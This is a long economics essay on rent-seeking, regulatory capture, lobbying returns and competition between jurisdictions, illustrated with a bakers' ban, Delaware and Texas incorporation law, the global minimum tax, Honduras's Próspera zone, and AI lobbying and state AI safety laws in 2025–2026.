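The villagers in Benin planted trees because they expected the boundary stones to stay where they were. If a farmer could gain land by persuading officials to move a stone, lobbying might pay better than planting. Constitutional economists treat the rules as separate from the play within them, and hope that people who can't change the rules will compete by producing. Their critics reply that the rules are often the most valuable prize in the game, so players will compete for them too. Some of these critics came from the same school. Gordon Tullock, who wrote *The Calculus of Consent* with Buchanan, explained how people waste resources pursuing legal privileges. The Chicago economist George Stigler, a defender of free markets, argued that industries usually get the regulation they want.

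### Three bakers and sixty households

Suppose the three bakers ask the town council to ban new bakeries and fix the price of a loaf at 4 coins. As with their earlier price agreement, they gain 80 coins a year and their customers lose 120. Each baker gains about 27 coins, and if the town has sixty households, each household loses 2.

If winning over the council costs 20 coins, one baker could pay all of it and still profit. A campaign against the ban might also cost 20 coins and would save the households 120 together, but a household that paid for it alone would lose 18. The households could split the cost at a third of a coin each, but each would get the cheaper bread whether or not it paid, so each has a reason to let the others pay.

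Mancur Olson made this argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A later summary, *Collective action* (2008), explains that if two firms share a benefit equally, each gets half of whatever its own lobbying wins. With ten firms, each gets only a tenth, and the share keeps shrinking as the group grows. Members of a small group can also bargain, because each of them notices when another stops contributing.

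Large groups need what Olson calls selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person has contributed. Some trade unions make membership a condition of employment. American farm organisations get most of their members by deducting dues from the rebates farmers receive from cooperatives. The unemployed have no comparable way to reward or punish one another. Established and well-paid groups usually have more selective incentives available, so Olson expected collective action to favour them overall.

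A group's size alone is a poor guide to whether it will organize. The sociologist Pamela Oliver points out that women and Black Americans have built much larger movements than Armenian Americans or paraplegics, because a large group contains more people who might contribute. Some members may also gain more than others. If an inn buys a quarter of the town's bread, the ban costs it 30 coins a year, and it would fund the campaign against the ban by itself. Olson's theory allows for this case, in which the member with the most at stake pays and the rest benefit.

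### Do old democracies seize up?

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Olson applied the argument to whole countries. He used the term "distributional coalition" for a group organised to win a larger share of income instead of adding to it. If a coalition's members earn 1 per cent of the national income, they bear about 1 per cent of any damage they do to the economy. They can therefore profit from a law that brings them 1 coin and costs the country nearly 100. A union federation that covers most workers would bear much more of the damage, so it has more reason to avoid causing it.

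Organising takes time, so Olson expected coalitions to build up in countries that stay stable for long periods, where they would slow decisions and resist new technology. Dictatorship, war and occupation had destroyed many of these coalitions in Germany, Japan and Italy, whose economies grew very quickly after 1945, while Britain, which had kept its coalitions, grew slowly.

Tests of Olson's theory have given mixed results. Kwang Choi estimated how much time coalitions had to form in various rich democracies, and found slower growth where they had more time. Olson found a similar pattern among American states. But when Virginia Gray and David Lowery examined each state's interest groups instead of using the state's age as a proxy, they found little support for the theory. Jac Heckelman reviewed the research in 2007 and judged that more of it supported Olson than not.

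Much of the favourable evidence has a competing explanation. Germany and Japan had lost factories but kept skilled workers, and economists would expect such countries to recover quickly even if their lobbies had survived. Both slowed down later, which fits both Olson's theory and the end of a recovery.

### How an industry acquires its rules

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He listed four favours an industry may seek from the state: cash, control over the entry of rivals, measures that hold back substitutes or promote complements, and help in fixing prices.

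Stigler asked why American oil refiners had sought import quotas instead of cash. The quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. He answered that a cash subsidy would attract new refiners, who would claim a share of it. Controls on entry avoid this problem. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not admitted any new airline to the main routes since its creation in 1938.

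Stigler also tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks, so he expected stricter limits where the average rail journey was short. He expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good. For four-wheel trucks, the data fitted all three expectations, and the three factors together accounted for about half the variation between states. For six-wheel trucks, they accounted for only a quarter, and the link with road quality could easily have been due to chance.

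These results suggest a contest among several interests more than an industry writing its own rules, because the limits hurt the trucking firms they regulated. The effect of road quality is also what one would expect if officials were trying to protect the highways.

Economists now call it regulatory capture when a regulator serves an industry at the public's expense. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler never used the phrase in that article. According to an anniversary essay in ProMarket, he "overclaims". Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a milder version of the idea by the economist Sam Peltzman, in which a rule can benefit the public and still weaken competition. For example, drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which large firms can afford more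 easily than small ones.

The airlines' history shows that capture can end. Congress opened the industry to competition in 1978, although most of the big airlines objected, and the Civil Aeronautics Board closed in 1985. Peltzman suggested that the airlines had less left to defend by then, because they had spent much of their protected income on competing for passengers with extra flights. This explanation fits trucking less well, because truckers still enjoyed large rents when Congress opened their industry in 1980, and they fought to keep them.

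### The cost of the chase

Customers lose 120 coins a year to the bakers' ban, and 80 of those go to the bakers. Economists used to count only the remaining 40, the town's net loss, as the damage from such a privilege. Tullock pointed out in 1967 that the bakers would spend up to 80 coins a year to get and keep the ban. Money spent on lawyers and lobbyists pays for work that produces no bread, so if the bakers spend all 80 this way, the town loses the full 120. *The Welfare Costs of Rent-Seeking* (Makovi 2015) explains that this spending turns an apparent transfer into a misuse of resources.

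Anne Krueger named this activity "rent-seeking" in 1974. She estimated that the rents from government controls were worth about 7 per cent of national income in India in 1964, and that import licences alone were worth about 15 per cent in Turkey in 1968. Some Indian firms built larger factories than they needed because officials allotted import licences according to capacity. A bribe only transfers money to the official, but if people spend years preparing for examinations to get the job that attracts bribes, that time is lost to productive work. Krueger's figures measure the rents, and they equal the waste only if people spend as much pursuing the rents as the rents are worth.

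Tullock later noticed that privileges are hard to abolish even when nobody gains much from them any more. Suppose each baker's place under the ban can be sold as a licence. The licence brings in about 27 coins a year, so at 10 per cent interest it sells for about 267. The original bakers keep the gain when they sell. A young baker who borrows 267 coins to buy a licence earns only an ordinary return, but would lose the whole sum if the council repealed the ban. Tullock called this the transitional gains trap. Holcombe (2019) explains in *Transitional gains and rent extraction* that the price of the asset already includes the value of the future rents.

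The households could buy the bakers out. At the same interest rate, repeal is worth 1,200 coins to them and all three licences cost 800. But they would have to organise to raise the money, and they failed to organise when the bakers first asked for the ban. Generous compensation might also encourage the next group to seek a privilege.

Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, calls the harm from schemes such as New York's taxi licences irreversible. He praises Dublin's plan to give new licences to existing operators, who could sell them to newcomers. But an Irish court struck down that plan in 2000, and the government opened the trade to all qualified drivers. New York's licences lost most of their value after Uber and similar firms found a way around them. Living Economics reports that many owners could not repay the loans they had taken out to buy their licences. So privileges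 can end, but the loss often falls on late buyers who never received the original gain.

Privileges may also affect what talented people do with their lives. In *Entrepreneurship: Productive, Unproductive, and Destructive* (1990), William Baumol argued that societies differ less in how many enterprising people they have than in what the rules reward them for doing. In ancient Rome, a man of high standing could get rich respectably from land, moneylending or public office, but trade carried less honour and was often left to freed slaves. The Romans knew about the water mill but rarely used it. In imperial China, ambitious men spent years studying for the examinations that led to official posts. North's pirates illustrate the same idea. Baumol concluded optimistically that a government can redirect enterprise by changing the rules, without changing people's characters. But if lobbying pays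 best, some of the most enterprising people will work to prevent that change.

### What a dollar of lobbying buys

In 2004 Congress passed a one-year tax holiday that let American companies bring home foreign profits and pay 5.25 per cent tax on them instead of the usual 35. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, found that firms that had lobbied for the holiday saved more than $220 for every dollar they spent on lobbying, a return of 22,000 per cent. According to Tax Research UK's *22,000%* (2009), 93 large multinationals spent $283 million and saved more than $62 billion.

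This figure is weak evidence of what lobbying usually earns, because it comes from a campaign that succeeded. If firms had one chance in 220 of winning such a tax break, they would only break even on average. The saving is also measured against a tax bill that many firms would not have paid, because without the holiday they could have left the money abroad. Stephen Mazza, one of the researchers, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby* (2009) that nobody knows whether the return is normal, because the benefit of lobbying is usually impossible to estimate.

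Firms that hadn't lobbied could use the holiday too. American companies brought home $312 billion under it, which at the same tax rates implies a total saving of about $93 billion. Roughly a third of that went to companies outside the group of 93 firms, which were free riders in Olson's sense.

Karam Kang estimated that lobbying over American energy policy earned an average return of about 130 per cent. She found that lobbying changed a bill's chance of passing only slightly, but the bills were so valuable that a slight change was worth paying for. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of campaign contributions and votes in Congress. In roughly three quarters of the results, contributions had no clear effect or appeared to reduce support for the donor's position.

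These findings are hard to reconcile with Tullock's theory and with the view that money buys everything. In the simplest contest model, two rivals together spend half the value of the prize, but the 93 firms spent less than 0.5 per cent of what they saved. Free riding may explain part of the gap. Firms may also spend little because they expect the money to achieve little, in which case the firms in the 2004 campaign were unusually lucky.

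### AI companies in the 2026 elections

In the United States, two groups with opposing aims spent heavily in 2026 to influence the rules for AI. They used super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that such committees spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state AI laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

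The table shows some of the main contests. The last two rows come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Contest | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, and Public First about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
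| Colorado 8th District | Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future spent $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary, and a group seeking stricter rules later spent $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |

Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat was not clearly a success for Leading the Future. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5 per cent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Most of Leading the Future's general election money went to safe seats.

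Spending on safe seats makes a political committee look more powerful than it is. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reports that the cryptocurrency network Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in about 92 per cent of its races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Leading the Future had not secured the national law it wanted by the election. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from June that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, but Congress did not pass it. According to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026), published in late September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the vote was a weak one on electricity costs. Democrats then won control of Congress. Londono (2026),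 in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the new members to want stricter regulation, but any bill will have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.

The election results may understate what the money achieved. A company that opposes federal rules only needs to block them, and it is hard to tell whether a bill failed because of lobbying or would have failed anyway. Some politicians may also have dropped a proposal to avoid becoming the next target, which would not appear in any spending record.

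Still, this is a difficult case for a simple version of Olson's theory. The firms were few and rich, but they disagreed about the rules and spent much of their money opposing each other. Voters, whom Olson would expect to stay disorganised, rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. A data centre's neighbours bear a noticeable share of its costs, which gives them a reason to organise. They also didn't have to build a lasting lobby, because they could vote on the question directly.

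Peltzman's warning about the cost of compliance applies to both networks. A developer may sincerely want safety rules and also benefit if smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. The RAISE Act limits this advantage by applying only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A single national law could also spare small firms from following fifty sets of rules, while removing the strictest ones.

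### Remedies that players can use too

Buchanan's generality principle would forbid laws that single out a group for favours. But the 2004 tax holiday was worded generally. Any company with foreign profits could use it, yet two thirds of the benefit went to the 93 firms. To stop such laws, a court would have to look at who gains from them, and almost every law benefits some people more than others.

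Requiring a supermajority makes a privilege harder to obtain, but it also favours existing rules, as Buchanan's critics complained. A sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date, would force the bakers to win their ban again, but it also gives politicians a regular occasion to ask the bakers for support. The 2004 holiday expired on schedule, but by 2011 a group of large companies was lobbying for another, which Congress refused.

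Making an agency independent protects its regulators from politicians, but not necessarily from the industry they deal with every day. The Civil Aeronautics Board was independent throughout the forty years it kept new airlines off the main routes.

North, Wallis and Weingast trust open entry for organisations more than Olson did. He feared that a society where groups form freely would slowly fill with distributional coalitions. Both may be right, since a new group can attack an old privilege and then ask for one of its own. The two AI networks checked each other to some extent, but candidates and voters who belonged to neither still had to live with the results. Competition between organisations does little to protect people who can't afford one.

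All these remedies are rules, so someone has to enforce them against people who would gain by breaking them. In 1985 the US Congress passed a law that required the budget deficit to fall every year. It relaxed the targets in 1987 and replaced the system in 1990. A constitution can have judges enforce its rules, but politicians choose the judges and officials have to carry out their rulings. Weingast argued that citizens must be ready to resist a breach together. Resisting together raises the problem of the sixty households again, though the problem is smaller when the rule is simple. More people will notice a state's tariff on its neighbour's bread than a bakery licence with needlessly strict conditions.

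### Raising the price of change

Constitutional economists can accept most of this and reply that the rules can stay within the players' reach, as long as changing them is more trouble than it is worth to the people who want the change. In an introduction for Econlib, Munger writes that rules deserve "a presumption, not worship", and that people should be more cautious about changing constitutional rules than ordinary policies because constitutional rules shape all later bargaining.

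Germany's limit on government borrowing, which parliament wrote into the constitution in 2009, shows how this can work. In 2023 the constitutional court enforced it by blocking the government from moving €60 billion of unused borrowing into a climate fund. In 2025 two-thirds majorities in both chambers loosened the limit to allow more spending on defence and infrastructure. The rule constrained ordinary majorities for years until a much broader majority changed it, which is roughly what Buchanan wanted from a constitution.

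But a rule that is hard to change is also worth more to the group that wins it. William Landes and Richard Posner argued in 1975 that interest groups gain from independent courts because the courts keep enforcing the laws these groups have won, even after the politicians who passed them have gone. Suppose the bakers' ban is worth 80 coins a year to them and an ordinary law lasts two years. The bakers will pay up to 160 coins for it. A ban written into a constitution that lasts twenty years would be worth 1,600, ignoring interest, so the bakers would still gain from a constitutional amendment that cost five times as much to win as an ordinary law. To deter them, the cost of winning a rule has to rise at least in proportion to how long the rule lasts.

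The reply is therefore stronger when the constitution already forbids privileges than when it contains them. A town could try to get the benefit without the risk by requiring two thirds of the council to grant a privilege but only a simple majority to repeal one. The bakers would then have good reason to call their ban a health regulation, and the town would need a judge the bakers had not helped to choose to decide whether it was really a privilege.

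## Does competition between jurisdictions improve the rules?

A household that can't get the bakers' ban repealed can move to a town without one. It doesn't need to organise a campaign, and it keeps the whole benefit of moving, so Olson's free-rider problem doesn't arise. In jurisdictional competition, jurisdictions compete through their rules for people, firms and capital that can move. Its supporters hope that the fear of losing residents will discipline governments where elections don't. Its critics expect governments to court those who can leave at the expense of the rest.

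### Voting with one's feet

Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, argued that people reveal how much they want public goods, such as parks and police, when they choose where to live. A family that picks a suburb with high taxes and good schools shows that it thinks the schools are worth the taxes. Tiebout was replying to economists of the 1950s who thought that no market could reveal these wishes, because anyone who expects to be taxed according to their wishes has a reason to understate them.

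Tiebout's model needs seven assumptions:

- People can move freely to the community that suits them best.
- They know how communities differ in taxes and services.
- There are many communities to choose from.
- Nobody has to live near a job, because everyone lives on dividends.
- One community's services neither help nor harm another.
- Each community has an ideal size, because something in it is fixed.
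- Communities below that size try to attract people, and those above it try to lose them.

The fixed resource might be a beach. If 13,000 residents need 500 yards of it, a town with 600 yards can't take in twice as many people. Those left out must find a similar town or settle for something worse. Tiebout called the model extreme, and most of its assumptions plainly fail for people with jobs and families.

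Competition may still work even if only some people can move. The bakers' ban costs each household 2 coins a year, so at 10 per cent interest a household would pay at most 20 coins once to escape it permanently. If moving costs 50 coins, nobody will move just to escape the ban. But a family that is moving anyway can choose the other town at no extra cost, and a council that wants such families has a reason to repeal the ban for everyone. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, which draws on a survey of more than 500 households, argues that a small group of informed movers can discipline local governments in this way.

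The economist Albert Hirschman was less sure that departures help those who stay. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he distinguished leaving a failing organisation (exit) from complaining to it (voice). He had seen that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though customers could send their goods by truck. The customers who cared most about good service, and complained most persistently, had switched to trucks, and public money covered the railway's losses. A town can decline in the same way if the parents who would have fought for better schools are the first to leave.

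### Discovering better rules

Tiebout took people's wishes and the available services as given. Vanberg and Kerber (1994), in *Institutional Competition Among Jurisdictions*, apply Hayek's view of competition to governments. A legislator can't know in advance which rule will work best. If jurisdictions try different rules, people and capital move towards the better ones, and other governments copy them. Everyone can learn more when the rules vary more.

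Vanberg and Kerber admit that competition between jurisdictions works less well than a market for bread. Moving house costs far more than changing bakers, and people who move lose the benefit of their local knowledge and contacts. Moving money is easier, so governments feel pressure from investors first. Politicians also have weaker incentives than business owners, because the gains from a better rule are spread among all residents.

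Competition between governments also needs rules. A government can gain resources by running better courts, but also by stopping its citizens from leaving or by sending an army. Vanberg and Kerber would judge these rules by whether they make governments serve their citizens. They suggest protecting free movement, limiting governments' agreements not to compete, and, since no empty land is left for new countries, perhaps letting regions secede.

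In *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, Barry Weingast (1995) describes a similar set of rules for a federation, which he calls market-preserving federalism. He argues that federalism helped protect markets in England and the United States by limiting what the state could take. Under these rules, each level of government has its own powers, and the lower governments are the main regulators of the economy. They share a common market, so a state can't block goods from its neighbours. They also face a hard budget constraint, which means nobody will rescue them if they overspend. Finally, the central government can't abolish the arrangement at will.

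A state could protect its bakers from the competition that Weingast relies on if there were no common market, and could subsidise them at other states' expense if there were no budget constraint. After eight American states defaulted on their debts in the early 1840s, Congress refused to take over the debts, and many states then wrote limits on borrowing into their constitutions.

But *Bailouts, budget constraints, and leviathans* (2003) objects that theories of this kind don't explain how hard budget constraints arise or why they last. A central government strong enough to impose them may also be strong enough to overrule the states. Weingast's own dilemma about a state strong enough to rob its citizens thus also applies to a central government and its states.

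### How a race to the bottom works

Suppose two valleys compete for a mill. The mill's smoke does 6 coins of damage a year, and a filter that would stop it costs the mill 4 coins a year. If all the smoke stays in the valley, a council can save the mill 4 coins by cutting the mill's taxes, which costs residents 4, or by letting it remove the filter, which costs them 6. The tax cut is cheaper for residents, so competition lowers the mill's taxes but leaves the filter in place.

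Now suppose that the pollution drifts over the hills, so that people outside both valleys bear 4 of the 6 coins of damage. Waiving the filter requirement then costs a council's own residents only 2 coins, which makes it the cheaper concession to the mill. Both councils waive it, so neither gains an advantage. The mill saves 4 coins, while people in the valleys and beyond lose 6.

A council may also favour the mill at its own residents' expense. Suppose a road costs 10 coins a year to maintain, and the mill's carts would add 2 more. A town that already has the road gains from hosting the mill if it pays more than 2 in tax. Because the mill can leave and the residents can't, two identical towns competing for it bid its tax down to about 2, and the residents pay the other 10.

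The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn thinks such failures are likely because states take on the tasks that private markets fail to perform, and a market among states will probably fail at the same tasks. In *The New Systems Competition*, Sinn (2002) calls this the Selection Principle. For example, a private road owner that charged each cart only the extra cost it caused would go bankrupt, which is one reason governments build roads.

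Sinn uses Buchanan's veil of uncertainty to argue that free movement can undermine the welfare state. People who don't yet know whether their children will be rich or poor might all agree to insure them through taxes and benefits. Once the children grow up, the successful ones gain by moving to a country with lower taxes and the poor gain by moving to one with higher benefits, so each country has a reason to offer less insurance. New York expanded its welfare benefits in the late 1960s and, in Sinn's account, attracted poor people from across the country before nearly going bankrupt in 1975. He wants migrants to join a new country's welfare system only after a delay.

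In the critique of Buchanan's disarmament contract, a right of exit protected the weak party, but here it lets the lucky party escape a promise. So exit makes an agreement fairer when people use it to avoid exploitation, but not when they use it to avoid paying what they promised.

Bank regulators are tempted to keep rules loose when foreigners hold many of a bank's bonds, because the bank can then take risks partly at the foreigners' expense. Sinn (1996), in *The Subsidiarity Principle and Market Failure in Systems Competition*, calls the result a "competition of laxity".

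Sinn's principle is a useful warning, but it doesn't hold in general. Governments also act because lobbies ask them to, as the bakers' ban shows, and competition may well destroy such privileges. Sinn accepts that competition forces badly run countries to become more efficient, and that a central authority might do even worse than competing states. Showing that competition fails therefore doesn't settle what should replace it.

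### Delaware and its rivals

An American company can incorporate in any state, regardless of where it does business, and the law of the state it chooses governs disputes between its managers and shareholders. Changing states takes only a vote and some paperwork, so incorporation comes unusually close to the free movement in Tiebout's model. Delaware has long attracted most large companies, and their fees and taxes pay for much of its government.

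William Cary, a former chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in 1974 that Delaware was winning a race to the bottom. Managers choose where a company incorporates, so he thought a state attracts companies by favouring managers over shareholders. The law professor Roberta Romano, building on work by Ralph Winter, replied that investors pay less for shares in a company with bad rules, so managers who want to raise money cheaply have a reason to choose good ones.

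Romano's argument is strongest before a company sells its shares, when the founders bear the cost of a bad choice, and weaker afterwards. Suppose a founder owns 20 per cent of a company but controls most of the votes. Looser rules could allow a deal that pays the founder $5 million and costs the company $8 million. The founder would lose $1.6 million as a shareholder but still gain $3.4 million overall, while the other shareholders would lose $6.4 million.

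Studies of company values haven't settled the argument. *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (Daines 2001) found that companies incorporated in Delaware had significantly higher market values relative to their assets than similar companies incorporated elsewhere. *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (Subramanian 2004) found this advantage only among small companies, and only from 1991 to 1996. Larger companies, which made up 98 per cent of the sample by size, showed no effect in any year up to 2002. *Does Delaware Incorporation Affect Firm Value?* (Francis 2015) reports evidence of a negative effect.

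Nevada should be an easier test, since in 2001 it freed directors and officers from much of their liability to shareholders. Yet Eldar (2017), in *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value*, found no convincing evidence that incorporating there lowers share prices. All these comparisons are weakened because companies choose their state, and those that choose Nevada may be the ones that lose least from its rules.

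The rivalry intensified in January 2024, when a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla. Musk moved Tesla and SpaceX to Texas. In March 2025 Delaware passed a law known as SB 21. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) notes that many saw the law as an effort to win back companies thinking of leaving. Previously, a deal between a company and its controlling shareholder avoided the courts' strictest review only if independent directors and outside shareholders both approved it. Under SB 21, either approval is enough for most such deals.

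The Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's pay in December 2025. In February 2026 it upheld SB 21, including its application to past deals. This retroactive application should trouble a constitutional economist, because people who had bought shares under the old rule lost some of its protection after paying for it.

Investors' reaction to SB 21 is also disputed. Kenneth Khoo and Roberto Tallarita, in *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform*, find that the law lowered the value of Delaware companies. Those with two classes of shares, which often give founders extra votes, did about 2.4 per cent worse. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (2025) makes a simpler comparison, in which the share prices of Delaware companies and others moved alike. Khoo and Tallarita's result is more informative about Cary's fear because they looked separately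 at the companies where insiders had most to gain. But share prices were moving for many other reasons that spring.

The law's sponsor expected it to "dramatically stem the tide" of departures, according to Spotlight Delaware. The table shows what happened next. The first row comes from Glass Lewis' *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends Part 1* (2026), and the second from Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* (2026). The third combines counts from *DExit* (2026) and Jenkins' *IPOs* (2026). The 2026 shares cover the first half of the year.

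| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US companies asking shareholders to approve a change of state | 17 | 28 | 44 |
| Delaware's share of newly listed companies worth over $250 million | over 80% | 77% | 87% |
| Delaware's share of newly listed companies of all sizes | over 80% | just under 62% | 67% |

Of the 44 companies in 2026, 20 wanted to leave Delaware and 13 wanted to move there. Texas attracted 16, compared with two the year before. Analysis Group counted 33 large public companies that left Delaware between January 2024 and July 2026 and five that moved there. But Verstein, in *An Update on DExit, from the Corporate Census*, found that about 30 per cent more corporations formed in Delaware in 2025 than in 2024, most of them private. The increase began before the legislature announced SB 21, so the law probably did not cause it.

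Early departures fit Cary's account better than Romano's. Glass Lewis' *The State of US Reincorporation in 2025* (2025) found that 55 per cent of proposals that spring came from companies with a significant or controlling shareholder, although the proportion fell to 29 per cent later in the year. Texas now lets companies require shareholders to own up to 3 per cent of the shares, worth $15 billion in a $500 billion company, before they can sue on the company's behalf.

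Delaware's experience shows that a state can change its law quickly when a few companies leave, but nobody has shown that the new law is better for shareholders. Companies that moved to Texas can't count on its rules lasting either. Texas elected a Democratic governor, Gina Hinojosa, in November 2026. The Newsday column *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026) predicts that the technology founders who pushed for insider control will lose influence.

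### Taxing what can leave

In 1987 Germany announced a 10 per cent tax on interest, to be collected by banks. According to Sinn, DM 3 billion of long-term capital flowed into the country in the year before the announcement, and DM 95 billion flowed out in the year after. The government withdrew the tax four months after introducing it.

Company taxes fell more slowly. The United States cut its rate from 46 to 34 per cent in 1986, and many countries followed. By 1992, the average tax burden on American companies' subsidiaries in the fifteen countries that later made up the EU had fallen by more than 12 percentage points. The Tax Foundation, an American research group, puts the average official rate across the world at about 40 per cent in 1980 and between 23 and 24 per cent in 2024. These figures suggest that countries competed to lower their rates, though rates stayed well above zero. Revenue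 from company taxes has not fallen as a share of rich countries' national income, partly because governments removed exemptions when they cut rates.

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for multinational companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If such a company earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent, its home country can collect another €10 million. The low rate no longer saves the company anything, so the low-tax country may as well collect the €10 million itself. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15 per cent for large multinationals in 2025.

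The United States, the largest home of multinationals, rejected the agreement in January 2025. A year later, the participating countries kept the minimum tax but agreed to exempt groups with American parents from most top-up taxes that other countries charge on profits earned outside their borders. A country may still top up the tax on profits earned within its borders, so Bermuda can keep taxing American subsidiaries there.

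Sinn warned that if countries harmonised company taxes, they would compete by building too much infrastructure for companies instead. By his reasoning, the minimum tax would also encourage governments to offer companies other benefits. The tax treats some tax credits more favourably than a low rate, so governments can still compete with those credits or with subsidies.

### A zone that the next government rejected

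Special zones let a country try new rules in a small area, which fits Hayek's warning about untested constitutions. An unusually far-reaching Honduran law of 2013 allowed privately run zones with their own taxes, regulations and courts. In the best known, Próspera, on the island of Roatán, companies could choose which country's regulations to follow.

Many Hondurans saw the zones as a surrender of sovereignty. Congress repealed the law unanimously in 2022, and the American company behind Próspera claimed about $10.7 billion in damages, roughly a third of the country's annual output, under a trade treaty. The company says Honduras promised it fifty years of legal stability. In 2024 Honduras withdrew from the World Bank's arbitration convention, and its Supreme Court ruled the zones unconstitutional. The arbitration continued, and in February 2025 the tribunal rejected Honduras's argument that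 the company should have gone to Honduran courts first. President Nasry Asfura inherited the case when he took office in January 2026.

Both sides can find support in constitutional economics. Investors won't build if each new Congress can cancel the rules they rely on, which is the problem that North and Weingast thought England had solved. But Buchanan would ask who agreed to a promise that binds voters for fifty years. The residents of a zone can leave it, whereas taxpayers elsewhere in Honduras would have to pay the damages. So far the zone has provided more evidence about how hard such a promise is to sustain than about whether its rules were better.

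### State laws on AI

American states are writing different rules for the same few AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

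This looks like the process that Vanberg and Kerber describe. New York modelled much of the final version of its law on California's, and Illinois added something new. But a developer usually offers the same model everywhere. If it meets New York's deadline and Illinois's audit rule for all its products, nobody can compare what happens in the two states. A strict state also in effect makes rules for people who can't vote there. The political scientist David Vogel described a similar pattern in car emissions, which he called the "California effect". Once manufacturers met California's standards, they had less reason to resist them elsewhere.

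That is also the best argument for a single national law. The failed three-year proposal of 2026 followed earlier attempts to override state AI laws. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing them, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove in July 2025. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. Overriding the states without setting a national standard would end both the competition between them and the rules they have made. It would also fail Weingast's test, because the central government would be taking back the states' power to regulate.

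In the documented cases, AI developers have mostly threatened to leave strict jurisdictions rather than left, though supporters of light regulation warn that strict rules will drive them away. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the planned AI law, but he withdrew the remark within days. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving California over the state's scrutiny of its restructuring. OpenAI denied planning to leave and promised the state's attorney general that it would stay. Elon Musk did move companies from California to Texas, but he said the final reason was a law about schools and gender identity.

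Moving an office would achieve little anyway, because these laws also apply to developers that serve customers in the state. Legal Theory Blog's *Edwards & Chatman on DExit for Dollars* (2026) describes a similar limit in company taxes. A company can escape Delaware's annual charge by reincorporating elsewhere, but not Texas's tax on business done in Texas. A developer would likewise have to give up its Californian customers to avoid California's AI law. Companies do sometimes withhold a product, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept a new AI model from the EU, citing unclear rules. An AI agent might move more easily than its developer if someone can copy it to a computer abroad.

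Countries can undercut one another more easily than these states can, because a model trained under loose rules can cause harm far away, like the valleys' smoke. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" through the G20, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. It would set a common floor, like the minimum tax, which works because other countries can collect the tax that a low-tax country doesn't. A compact would need a similar way to enforce its rules, such as refusing market access to models from countries that don't apply them.

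### Rules for the rivals

Vanberg and Kerber warn that governments, like bakers, have good reason to agree not to compete, and that they can use claims of cross-border harm as an excuse. The example of the two valleys suggests how to tell a justified agreement from an excuse. A shared minimum standard is justified for smoke that crosses the hills, but not for smoke that stays in the valley, where residents already have a reason to object. An AI compact based on this principle would cover dangerous capabilities and the reporting of serious incidents, and leave matters such as AI in local schools to each country.

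Free movement, a common market and a credible refusal to bail out governments would still be needed alongside the floor. The Delaware case also suggests a rule that gives the people who would lose from a move a say in it. If a controlled company could change states only with the approval of its outside shareholders, a state would gain little by favouring controlling shareholders, at least among companies already listed. Such a rule would have to come from the federal government or a stock exchange, because any state that adopted it alone would give controlling shareholders another reason to leave.

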